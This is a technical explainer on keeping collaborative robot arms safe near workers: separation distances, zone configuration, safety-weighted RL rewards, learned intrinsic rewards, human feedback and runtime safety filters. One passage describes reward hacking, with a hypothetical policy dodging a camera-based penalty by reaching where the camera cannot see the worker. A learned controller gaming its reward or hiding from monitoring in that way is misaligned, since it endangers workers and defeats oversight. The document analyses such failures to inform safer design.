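### When the calculated distance is too short

A calculated distance can be too short if a sensor reacts late. Zhang and colleagues' camera system updated the hand's position ten times a second, so a hand could move for up to 0.1 seconds before the next update, which is longer than the whole reaction time in their calculation. Adding 0.1 seconds to the reaction time raises the calculated distance from 0.35 to 0.46 metres, or from 0.53 to 0.72 metres at the standard walking speed.

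A sensor may also fail to see the person at all when the robot, a stack of trays or a second worker blocks its view, a problem called occlusion. Treating every hidden area as occupied would be safe, but it could stop the arm whenever somebody parked a trolley in front of a scanner. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, adapted a NIST tracking system to check for blocked views. The system used several laser scanners, so one could cover part of what another missed. Proximity sensors on the robot's surface are another option, since they measure the gap directly and move with the arm.

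Reaching over the sensing field is a common problem with scanners near the floor, because when the scanner detects a worker's legs, her hand may already be most of an arm's length inside. According to Controls Drives Automation, a trade publication, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 covers reaching over, through and under a field that the person approaches at right angles. Pilz says the integrator uses the largest allowance that applies. The 0.08-metre allowance in Zhang and colleagues' calculation suits a camera that tracks hands. If a floor scanner let a hand get 0.8 metres inside undetected, the protective distance at that table would be 1.25 metres instead of 0.53.

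A person can also go around a safeguard. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) used a search algorithm to look for ways around safeguards in simulated robot cells. A virtual worker could combine six walking movements with six upper-body movements, and the program checked at each step whether the worker's arm could touch the robot. The algorithm received a reward when a collision could exceed the contact limits, which directed the search toward dangerous movements.

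Each of the six test cells had a deliberate flaw. In one, a pressure mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of it, but the virtual worker walked around the mat and reached behind the fence. In another, two robots had separate scanner fields, so the worker could enter one field and reach across to the other robot, which was still running. In a third, the worker passed through a light curtain and reached a protruding part of the robot before it had slowed enough.

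The search missed the flaw in only one of 60 runs, while random movements missed it in seven. This is a good way to check a layout before anyone builds it, but it can't show that a layout has no flaws, because the virtual worker had a limited set of movements. Huck and colleagues also rely on a human to decide whether each hazard is realistic.

Integrators have less guidance for testing speed and separation monitoring (SSM) than for measuring contact forces. StandICT.eu, a European site on standards, lists a US technical report on validating separation distances as still under development. Integrators can still measure how long the robot takes to stop from full speed with its heaviest payload, and move a test object through the places where a sensor might fail to detect a person.

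### Needless stops

A large protective distance reduces a robot's running time because people who are only passing by come within it and stop the robot. If this happens 30 times an hour and each stop and restart takes 10 seconds, the cell loses five minutes an hour, or about 8% of its running time.

Moving objects can cause the same loss of time. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a NIST test system that uses laser scanners to track people "or any moving objects". That design is cautious, but a passing cart can stop the arm as easily as a person can. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* looks at telling people from machines so that SSM wastes less time. This introduces the danger that the system mistakes a person for a machine, so an integrator should find out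 how often that happens before counting the time saved.

In a 2025 survey of German system integrators, 75% said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. The survey doesn't show how much of the lost performance was unnecessary.

### Zones drawn from recorded positions

One remedy is to find out where people walk. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera to record people's positions in two working factory cells over several shifts. Software classified each person as working at the cell or passing by. In both cells, people mostly stayed in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the safety zone.

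The team then listed several possible sizes for the zone in which the robot must stop. For each size, they used the distance formula to find the highest permitted speed, and replayed the recorded movements to count how often the robot would have stopped. They chose the size with the lowest cost:

cost = cₛλ + cₚ(1 − v/v₀)

where λ is the rate of stops, cₛ is the time lost per stop, v is the permitted speed, v₀ is the normal speed and cₚ is the time lost by running slower. Large zones cause more stops, while small ones force the arm to slow down or brake harder. Harder braking is often not an option for a robot with a heavy payload, because of the strain on its drives, the fixture and the workpiece.

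In one of the cells, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the hypothetical industrial arm in the table above, the same change would lower the permitted speed from 1.74 to 1.45 metres per second. That arm would be more productive only if avoiding stops saved more time than moving more slowly lost. Across the two cells, productivity rose by 9% on average over the test period. Bajrami and colleagues call their results indicative, and confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing all the data.

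The method assumes that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic. If a new walkway opens beside the cell, the robot will stop more often, but the smaller zone will still be large enough to protect people because every candidate must satisfy the formula. This method is the least risky of the remedies because the camera has no control over the robot and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before changing anything.

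The main obstacle is persuading factories to use it. The team found no customers beyond the two partner companies, which were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing. Companies also worried about data protection. Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the zone before commissioning, but the recordings have to come from a cell already in operation. Traffic also differed between cells of similar size and equipment, so data from one may not suit another.

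### Speed that changes with distance

The arm can also slow down gradually as a person approaches, instead of running at full speed until she crosses a line. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common industrial arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone and stops when she enters the red one. Bajrami and colleagues modelled cells with a finer version, in which the robot's speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one.

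If a sensor tracks the person continuously, the controller can solve the distance formula for the robot's allowed speed. The hypothetical industrial arm may approach at 2 metres per second when the person is 2.04 metres away, at about 1.5 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, and at 0.35 metres per second when the person is half a metre away. At 0.28 metres it must stand still. With a single fixed boundary set for full speed, it would have to stop at 2.04 metres.

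The formula limits only the speed towards the person, so the arm can move faster when it travels past or away from her. Planners can use this to slow only the parts of a path that lead towards the worker. In the bracket cell, the arm could return to the tray faster than it approached the bench.

Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and others that continuously adjusts the zones and plans the fastest stop the robot's motors allow. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed ISO/TS 15066 zones, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar adaptive method. Bajrami and colleagues note that such methods usually run in simulation or in a laboratory with one arm, and assume that the person's position is already known. Their own 9% came from working factories, but their method didn't change the robot's controller, so the figures don't show how much time Scalera's controller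 would save in a factory.

Other methods calculate every position the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops, and let the robot continue only if the two sets of positions don't overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that such methods can keep a robot moving with a person only about 0.2 metres away. At walking speed, a person covers that distance in an eighth of a second. The robot has to detect the person, do the calculation and brake within that time, so it must already be moving slowly.

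All these methods make the position sensor part of the safety system. If the camera places the worker half a metre too far away, the controller lets the robot move too fast. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people and raise the robot's speed accordingly, which can work well but makes the safety function harder to certify.

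### Slowing down instead of stopping

An arm that combines speed and separation monitoring (SSM) with power and force limiting (PFL) has to slow down as a worker approaches, but it doesn't have to stop. ISO 13855 allows for this in its definition of stopping distance, which notes that a machine can sometimes reach the intended level of safety while its parts are still moving.

In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) tested this combination on a KUKA iiwa arm. The arm had a full speed of 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.43 seconds. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, it needed a protective distance of 1.17 metres for a full stop. The team set a PFL speed of 0.42 metres per second. The arm needed 0.73 metres of separation to slow to that speed and another 0.60 metres to stop from it, so it had to start slowing 1.33 metres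 from the person.

A depth camera and a neural network located the person's head, shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. The team compared five arrangements before adding allowances for the size of each body part.

| Distance measured from | Arm slows at (m) | Arm stops at (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's base | Does not slow first | 1.97 |
| Robot's base | 2.13 | 1.40 |
| Each moving part | Does not slow first | 1.17 |
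| Each moving part | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Each moving part | 1.33 | 0.60, for the head only |

The arm repeated a pick-and-place task 20 times while a person reached in to replace an object. The last two arrangements were faster than the other three, and stopping only for the head was the fastest. Measuring from each moving part helps because a distance measured from the base must include the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres, even when the arm is folded on the far side of the table.

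One test cell built by Huck and colleagues shows why the head needs a separate rule. A scanner slowed the robot enough to make contact with the worker's arms and upper body acceptable, but she could bend over the table and put her head in the robot's path.

The hybrid depends on the camera recognising the head every time. Svarny and colleagues discarded detections with a confidence below 0.6, a threshold they chose by running the software on a scene with nobody in it. The threshold reduces false alarms, but the empty-scene test doesn't measure how often the system misses a real person. The team says the camera and software were not safety-rated.

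The hybrid also assumes that contact at the lower speed is safe. The team calculated a limit of 0.50 metres per second for a blow to the chest with a contact area of at least one square centimetre, and treated 0.42 as conservative. But 0.42 is too fast if a hand is trapped against the table, because the ISO contact formula, with the team's figure for the arm's mass, gives a force of about 400 newtons, well above the 280-newton limit. If this arm worked in the bracket cell, it would have to slow to about 0.30 metres per second wherever the gripper could pin the worker's hand, or to 0.15 if the assessor applied the 140-newton limit.

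## Training a robot to avoid harm through its rewards

A learned policy has no written path to check, unlike the program that has run the arm in the bracket cell so far. The designer shapes the policy's behaviour mainly through the reward, and many researchers have therefore tried to build safety into the reward. During training, the arm gains points for bringing brackets to the bench and loses points for coming close to the worker, moving fast near her or pressing on her.

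### Safety as part of the score

A reward for one time step in the bracket cell could be

r = p − aC − bV − cF

where p is the bracket's progress towards the bench, C is how close the arm is to the worker, V is its speed towards her and F is the contact force. The designer picks the weights a, b and c, and each of them sets an exchange rate. If progress is in centimetres and c is 0.1 per newton, ten newtons on the worker's hand cancel out one centimetre of progress.

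*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several ways of scoring safety in self-driving cars. The first three rows of the table adapt them to a robot arm, and the last row adds contact force.

| What costs points | Example for the bracket cell | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 100 points for touching the worker | Missing her face by a centimetre costs nothing |
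| Speed at the moment of collision | 100 points for each metre per second | Near misses still cost nothing |
| Closeness | More points per step as the gap shrinks | The arm also loses points while it hands her a bracket |
| Contact force | 1 point per newton | The penalty has no effect until the arm touches someone |

The review points out that road vehicle standards such as ISO 26262 don't define safety in a way that designers can use in a reward. Robot standards are slightly more useful because they contain limits in newtons and metres. But designers can't work out from a limit of 140 newtons how large the reward penalty for each newton of force should be.

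Designers often add hints to the reward to speed up training. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a common kind, potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Φ is a score for the state, such as minus the distance to the bench. Over an attempt of n steps, the discounted hints add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), whatever happens in between. The policy that was best without the hints therefore stays the best.

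This makes such hints safe to add, but they can't correct a reward whose penalty for hurting someone is too small. If Φ were the distance to the worker, the arm would gain points for backing away and lose about as many for coming near her again.

Ibrahim and colleagues also list reward hacking as one of the ways rewards go wrong. A policy hacks its reward when it scores points through a loophole without doing what the designer wanted. If the closeness penalty depends on a camera, for example, the bracket arm could avoid the penalty by reaching behind a stack of trays, where the camera can't see the worker's hand.

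### A penalty is a price

Suppose the arm earns 1 point for saving time by cutting across the worker's side of the bench. The penalty for touching her is 100 points, and the shortcut leads to contact with a probability of 0.005. The expected penalty is therefore 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points, which leaves an average gain of half a point, so the trained policy takes the shortcut. At 1,000 passes a day, the arm touches her about five times a day. The training has worked correctly, because this policy has a higher expected reward than one that avoids the shortcut.

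With this penalty, taking the shortcut increases the robot's expected reward whenever the probability of contact is below 1 in 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 1 in 1,000, which still allows almost one contact a day. The designer might want no more than one contact in a million hours, the highest rate of dangerous failure that performance level d allows. If the 1,000 passes take eight hours, meeting that limit would require a penalty of 125 million points.

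With such a large penalty, the best-scoring policy may be to leave the arm parked, because any movement near the worker carries some risk. The penalty also affects learning only if contacts occur during training. If one pass in 125 million ends in a contact, a simulation of ten million passes would probably include none, and the size of the penalty would make no difference.

Discounting can weaken the penalty further. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 points that comes 150 steps after the gain is worth only about 22. Taking the shortcut then increases the expected return at contact probabilities of up to 4.5%.

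Researchers have often set the penalty for crashing very low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimated, for several published driving rewards, how often a car could crash before it scored worse than a car that stayed still. For example, with a reward of one point per kilometre and a penalty of 100 points per crash, a car that crashed every 100 kilometres would break even. The paper estimated that even the strictest of these rewards would favour driving over standing still for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

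A reward is supposed to describe the task, and the task doesn't change as the driver improves, so the penalty for a crash shouldn't change either. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* makes this argument against keeping penalties low on the grounds that a beginner who is penalised heavily for every crash will learn not to drive at all. That reasoning would require the penalty to rise as the driving improved. The argument is convincing for robot arms too, since a worker's hand is no less valuable in the first week of training than it is later.

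### Learning an intrinsic reward

Hand-written rewards are hard to balance, because a robot arm can move dangerously if safety has too little weight and fail to do its task if safety has too much. An intrinsic reward that adjusts itself during training could reduce the need to tune this balance by hand.

The idea comes from Singh and colleagues, who in 2010 defined the best intrinsic reward as the one that leads a particular learner to the highest extrinsic reward. This intrinsic reward can differ from the extrinsic reward because real learners have limited data, memory and computing time. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), this work showed that intuition alone isn't always enough to devise a good reward. But Singh's team searched through every candidate reward, which is impractical when the reward is a neural network with thousands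 of parameters.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with two updates that alternate during training. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η the parameters of the intrinsic reward. Jᵉˣ is the extrinsic return, meaning the expected discounted sum of extrinsic rewards. Jᵉˣ⁺ⁱⁿ is the same sum with λ times the intrinsic reward added at every step. The inner update improves the policy on the combined reward:

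θ′ = θ + α ∂Jᵉˣ⁺ⁱⁿ/∂θ

The outer update then changes the intrinsic reward so that the extrinsic return rises:

η′ = η + β (∂Jᵉˣ/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

Here α and β are step sizes. The factor ∂θ′/∂η measures how much a small change in the intrinsic reward would change the new policy, and ∂Jᵉˣ/∂θ′ measures how much a change in that policy affects the extrinsic return.

Suppose θ is a single number for how widely the arm swings around the worker, and η is the intrinsic reward for swinging wide. If one more unit of η would have raised θ by 0.02, and each unit of θ raises the extrinsic return by 5, then one more unit of η would have raised the return by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. With β at 0.5, η rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so wide swings are rewarded slightly more in the next inner update.

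The algorithm can calculate ∂θ′/∂η because the inner update is itself a formula. For an action a in state s, it is

∂θ′/∂η = αλ (g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …) × ∂log π(a|s)/∂θ

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and gₖ is how much the intrinsic reward k steps later depends on η. Measuring ∂Jᵉˣ/∂θ′ directly would take a fresh attempt with the new policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old attempt and correct for the difference between the old and new policies' probabilities of choosing each action.

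They tested the method on 15 Atari games. It beat a standard learning algorithm on all of them, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because they tried several settings for it on each game and reported the best result, while the standard algorithm kept its default settings. In a test without such tuning, they trained five simulated bodies to move and delayed the extrinsic reward by 20 steps. The learned reward helped four but made the fifth, a four-legged "ant", perform worse.

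*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) presents the method as a special case of optimisation on two levels. The policy maximises the intrinsic return on the lower level, and the intrinsic reward maximises the extrinsic return on the upper one. Engineers tune the settings of other neural networks in a similar way, by training on one set of data and checking on another. The paper's own algorithm reached better final scores than Zheng's on the simulated tasks tested, although it was behind on some of them during the first half of training.

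Learning an intrinsic reward does not turn the penalty for harm into a limit. The outer update changes the intrinsic reward to raise the extrinsic return, so the intrinsic reward still depends on the penalties the designer chose. If the shortcut past the worker yields a higher extrinsic return even after the penalty, a better intrinsic reward can help the policy find that shortcut sooner.

A learned reward is also harder to inspect. Zheng and colleagues trained some policies on the intrinsic reward alone, and on four of the five bodies these did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on both rewards. An assessor who read only the designer's reward would have missed everything those policies learned from directly. The team also multiplied the extrinsic reward by 0.01 in these tests, while the intrinsic reward could reach 1 at every step. A 100-point penalty for touching someone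 would then shrink to 1, which the intrinsic reward from a single step could cancel. The outer update should correct this over time, but only if contacts occur in training.

### An industrial arm beside a worker

In *Deep reinforcement learning-based safe interaction for industrial human-robot collaboration*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a learned intrinsic reward to train an industrial arm that shares its space with a person. They wanted a policy that would keep accumulated risk low and still finish the task on time. They combined the intrinsic reward with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm for continuous movements, and called the result IRDDPG.

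*Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2023) describes a system whose software encloses the robot in four virtual capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and the worker's arm in one. The software calculates the robot's joint positions to place its capsules, tracks the worker's arm with a Kinect depth camera, and works out the distance between the robot and the arm. A neural network called the actor takes in the state of the scene and outputs the robot's next action.

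The designers wrote a fitness score that defines success:

fitness = λ₁ × risk score + λ₂ × task score

They also wrote an extrinsic reward to guide the robot towards high fitness, and another network learns the intrinsic reward. The actor trains on the sum of the two rewards. The outer update applies the chain rule as in Zheng's method, but it raises fitness instead of the extrinsic return.

To train the actor, a critic network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. Training reduces the average of

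(r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and μ(s′) is the action the actor would choose there. The actor then shifts its choices towards actions with a higher Q. Another network estimates future fitness in the same way. The actor, critic and fitness networks each have a second copy that steadies the training, and the intrinsic reward network brings the total to seven.

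Liu and colleagues tested IRDDPG only in simulation, with a model of an ABB industrial arm. They tried three pairs of weights for risk and task: 1 and 1, 2 and 1, and 1 and 2. With each pair, the intrinsic reward improved the fitness and made training more stable. They also compared IRDDPG with plain DDPG, TD3 (a more stable variant of DDPG) and VOCA. All four methods avoided collisions, but they all let the gap fall below the chosen safe distance of 0.1 metres for a time. IRDDPG did so for the shortest time.

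That result is in metres, but 0.1 metres is far less than SSM would require. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in a sixteenth of a second. Even for the slow arm at the shared table, the ISO formula gives 0.35 to 0.53 metres. Chen reports no contact forces, so readers also can't tell from the comparison whether a collision would stay within the limits for power and force limiting (PFL).

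Chen objects that the intrinsic reward was supposed to reduce the work of balancing risk against the task, yet the designers still chose λ₁ and λ₂ by hand, and nobody knows which values are best. Chen suggests adjusting them automatically during training. Chen also considers the comparison with TD3 not quite fair, because TD3 had no learned reward and IRDDPG builds on the older DDPG. Testing TD3 with an intrinsic reward would show how much of the improvement came from the reward itself.

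Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient and Responsive Robot Motion Controller for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a policy together with a separate hazard estimator. While the robot works, the controller keeps choosing a new intermediate goal along the task path to balance progress against avoiding the person. Some of this balancing happens after training, which might make it easier for an integrator to adjust.

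### Contact force in the reward

A robot cannot avoid contact when its task requires touching someone. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small arm, a UR3e, to pick up objects such as screws from a person's open palm. The policy takes in nine numbers and outputs a small movement in three dimensions. The nine numbers are the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity, each in three dimensions.

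The reward has four parts. The first subtracts points for the arm's distance from the hand and adds 500 when the arm reaches the object. The second depends on the contact force F, with a threshold of 50 newtons. The other two discourage jerky movement and encourage large steps far from the hand and small steps near it.

The paper writes the force term as a bonus below 50 newtons and a penalty above, but both formulas simplify to 50 − F. The threshold is therefore only the point where the score changes sign, and the 51st newton costs no more than the 49th. In the final version, the force term has a weight of 2. Leaving out the two smaller parts, a successful pick-up earns

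500 + 2 × (50 − F) = 600 − 2F

A pick-up at 10 newtons earns 580 points and one at 100 newtons earns 400. The total stays positive up to 300 newtons, which is above the ISO limit of 280 newtons for a blow to the hand. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, waiting one more step reduces the total by about 1%, or roughly 6 points, as much as pressing 3 newtons harder. The reward strongly favours a gentle touch but sets no maximum force.

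The team trained policies with different weights and tested them in 1,000 simulated attempts. With no force term, 52% of attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without slowing the arm. Doubling the weight alone made the arm too cautious. With the double weight and both movement terms, the arm was fast again and the rate fell to 0.2%, though the paper also reports one violation in 1,000 attempts, or 0.1%. In a cell that makes 1,000 pick-ups a day, these rates would mean one or two excessive contacts a day.

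Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy with two methods from constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on an expected cost and the algorithm maximizes reward within that limit.

| Method | Successful pick-ups (%) | Average time (s) | Average force (N) | Attempts above 50 N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2 | 0.50 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.3 | 0.35 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
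| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6 | 1.08 | 14.8 | 0.2 |

Constrained Policy Optimization had the lowest average force but the most violations, because its forces varied greatly from one attempt to another. A limit on average force is closer to a safety bound than a penalty, but it still allows single contacts that are much too hard.

ContactRL's results are in newtons, which makes them more useful to an integrator than a score would be. The 50-newton threshold comes from other research on contact forces, not from the ISO table. It is well below the table's 140 newtons for a trapped hand and slightly below the 58 newtons at which Behrens and colleagues' model predicts one person in ten would feel pain. However, 50 newtons would exceed the lowest ISO pressure limit for the hand, 190 newtons per square centimetre, on any contact area smaller than about 0.26 square centimetres. The head of a small screw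 under a gripper finger could easily be that small, and the team didn't measure pressure.

The team then ran 360 handovers with 12 people and a real arm. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. A safety filter was limiting the arm's energy, so the trials did not test the policy alone. In simulations with random variation in the actions, Mulkana and colleagues found that the policy alone could not guarantee safety. Even if the 360 trials were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.8%.

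The participants also made the task easier. The team had told them to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. A tired worker looking at something else might not help. In a separate test of 30 reaches, the real arm came within a centimetre of its target only half the time.

### Human feedback as a reward

A designer who can't put a number on comfort can have people judge the robot's behaviour instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training algorithm turns these judgements into a reward. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers use this method for robots that work with people. They screened 199 records and included 20 publications from 2020 to 2025.

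People in these studies compared pairs of behaviours, gave ratings, corrected the robot or demonstrated the right movement. Some researchers inferred feedback from camera images or brain signals. Human feedback was rarely enough by itself, so developers often trained a policy in simulation, then used people's judgements to refine it. Many of the studies had fewer than 25 participants. Only one measured perceived safety, and only one measured trust. The most common psychological measure was satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether a robot would hurt anyone.

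Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 44 people in virtual reality. Each participant sorted crates while a humanoid robot carried them back and forth. In a pop-up window, participants gave a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot had kept sufficient distance from others. One group could open the window at any time, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

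People in the prompted group gave more answers, 9.2 on average against 5.2, and reported no greater mental effort. But 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78% in the group that chose when to answer. By these averages, a prompted person gave about half as many negative answers. Although prompted participants had no less reason to complain, a robot learning from their answers would have had fewer complaints to learn from. The freely chosen answers also matched people's later ratings of perceived safety much better.

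The team suggests that people who saw the window just after the robot completed a delivery tended to be positive. The wording may also have contributed. The robot always stopped within 1 metre of anyone, so the distance was technically sufficient even when it felt too small.

The team measured physical danger as the inverse of the time to collision. A robot 2 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second would collide in 2 seconds, which gives a score of 0.5 per second. The freely chosen answers seemed to follow this score slightly better, but the evidence was weak. The experiment reported no forces in newtons, and the 1-metre stopping distance was fixed in the simulation rather than calculated with the ISO formula. The robot didn't learn during the sessions, so the experiment tested the quality of the feedback, not the safety of a policy trained on it.

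This kind of feedback suits perceived safety. A worker can tell the robot that it comes uncomfortably close to her face, which a table of contact limits wouldn't cover. But she can't judge whether a gripper would press with 130 newtons or 150. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) add that people can give wrong safety signals by mistake or on purpose, and that several people may want different things.

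### The case for rewards and the case against

The strongest argument for safety rewards is that they can make protective stops rarer. A stop function acts only when the worker is already too close, but a policy can learn to take a slightly longer path to avoid getting that close. If a cell loses about 8% of its running time to 30 stops an hour, a policy that avoided 20 of them would cut the loss to under 3%. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which idle time was 85% lower when people worked with robots that took account of them than in all-human teams.

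Rewards can also make a robot arm move more smoothly, which matters to workers who have to predict what it will do. In simulation, ContactRL produced less jerky motion than either constrained method. Smoother movement may also make the arm hit less hard, since ContactRL's violation rate was lowest when its reward included both movement terms.

Expected reward is an average, so a policy that scores very well on it may still do something dangerous in a situation that was rare or absent in training, such as a worker kneeling to pick up a dropped bracket. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that contact remains possible even with careful planning and avoidance, because people move unpredictably. The penalties for contact are also fixed once training ends. If the factory changes from plastic brackets to sheet metal, contact becomes far more harmful, but the policy keeps taking the same risks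 until someone retrains it.

Gu and colleagues point to similar gaps in earlier work on collaboration. In one study, a robot learned to help a person with packaging. Its reward was highly specific to that task, and the researchers didn't test the policy in the real world or with people who hadn't taken part in training. Robots that train only with copies of themselves also tend to work poorly with human partners.

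The objection is even stronger during training. Gu and colleagues note that a robot without a model of its surroundings can't avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. This harms nobody in simulation, but a policy training on a real arm would learn the penalty for contact by hitting the worker. People could watch and intervene, but Gu and colleagues consider this too labour-intensive for complex tasks.

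Training entirely in simulation avoids those injuries, but the policy then learns from a simplified model of a person. ContactRL simulated the hand as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kilograms, which had no fingers to trap and could not pull away as a startled person's hand would.

For these reasons, researchers who train robots to work near people often don't rely on the reward alone. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for comparing learning algorithms, assumes that a learned action might violate a safety constraint. It therefore lets users add separate safety functions, which can check the robot's movements many times between one policy decision and the next.

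## Enforcing the limits on a learned controller while it runs

A safety filter, or shield, is separate software between the policy and the motors. It passes a command on only if the bounds will still hold afterwards, and otherwise changes the command or stops the robot. As long as its assumptions hold, the filter can rule out a dangerous movement, whereas a penalty in the reward only makes the movement less likely.

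The filter uses only the positions of the arm and the worker, how fast each can move and how quickly the arm can brake. It doesn't depend on how the policy works, so a neural network with millions of parameters could choose the arm's movements in the bracket cell, even though nobody could check its response to every situation.

### One control cycle

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter for a six-jointed arm and tested it in simulation. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy proposes new joint positions. The filter runs every 4 milliseconds and repeats these steps:

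1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of the proposed movement, followed by a full stop along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could pass through before coming to rest.
3. It calculates all the space the person could occupy in that time if no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the arm and the person could not be in the same place at the same time, the arm makes the 4-millisecond movement. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that the filter verified.

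Engineers call this method reachability analysis. To keep the calculation fast, the filter encloses each part of the arm and the body in a slightly oversized capsule, and a check takes about half a millisecond.

Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker's hand at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds to stop. In the next 4 milliseconds, the arm moves 2 millimetres and the hand up to 8. While the arm brakes, it travels another 50 millimetres and the hand up to 400. The movement is therefore allowed if the hand is more than 460 millimetres away, ignoring measurement errors. If the hand is closer, the arm starts to brake, but it can speed up again in a later cycle if the worker pulls her hand back.

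The arm starts at rest, and the filter allows each movement only after verifying that the arm can stop safely from the end of it. A safe stop is therefore always available, whatever action the policy outputs next. The worker can still walk into the arm, but the arm will have stopped before contact.

Frequent checks let the robot arm work closer to people. If the filter checked only once per 200-millisecond action, a person's hand could move another 40 centimetres and the arm another 10 before the next check. The arm would then have to start braking at about 95 centimetres instead of 46.

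### Training with and without the filter

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the filter and one without. The simulated arm had to reach a target while a person, animated from a motion recording, walked up to the table and used a wrench. Training lasted 6,000 attempts.

With targets in random places, the unfiltered policy hit the person in about 20% of attempts, or roughly 1,200 times, while the filtered policy never did. Both eventually reached the target about 65% of the time, although the unfiltered policy learned slightly faster. About 10% of the filtered policy's attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

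The filter helped more when the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The unfiltered policy hit the person in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts during the second half. It never learned to reach the target, whereas the filtered policy learned to go around the person. Each collision ended the attempt, so the unfiltered policy had little chance to explore the space beyond the person. A large penalty for collisions didn't help.

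Both experiments used a single motion recording, with small changes to its position and starting time. The success rates might therefore be quite different with another person or task. The absence of collisions applies more broadly, because the filter accounts for every movement below 2 metres per second, not just the recorded ones.

### What filtered policies can do

A safety filter can keep a policy from hurting anyone, but it doesn't ensure that the policy performs its task well. *Human-Robot Gym* provides eight simulated tasks with a filter of this kind built in, and trains policies on six of them. For handovers, the filter lets the arm touch the person but slows it to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact.

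| Task | What the filter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | Stops the arm before contact | Solved |
| Pick up and place an object | Stops the arm before contact | Solved, with nearly 100% success for the best method |
| Lift an object together | Stops the arm before contact | Partly solved |
| Hand an object to a person | Slows the arm before contact | Partly solved |
| Take an object from a person | Slows the arm before contact | Not solved |
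| Stack objects together | Stops the arm before contact | Not solved |

The developers found that tasks were hard when they required skilled gripping or when the person moved in complex ways. When the ordinary reward came only with success, an extra reward for imitating a hand-written expert program helped. On the pick-and-place task, the policy outperformed that program.

The researchers also tested whether policies had merely memorised the recorded movements. They trained policies for the lifting task on seven of the nine recordings, and these policies did only slightly worse on the other two. This is encouraging, but two recordings can't represent the variety of people in a factory.

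### Limiting the energy of a contact

An arm moving at 5 millimetres per second takes 10 seconds to cover the last 5 centimetres of a handover. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a later version of the filter that lets the arm move faster by checking the arm's kinetic energy. For each possible contact, the filter checks whether the arm could trap the body part against a surface or between two parts of the robot. It rules out trapping if, for instance, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface.

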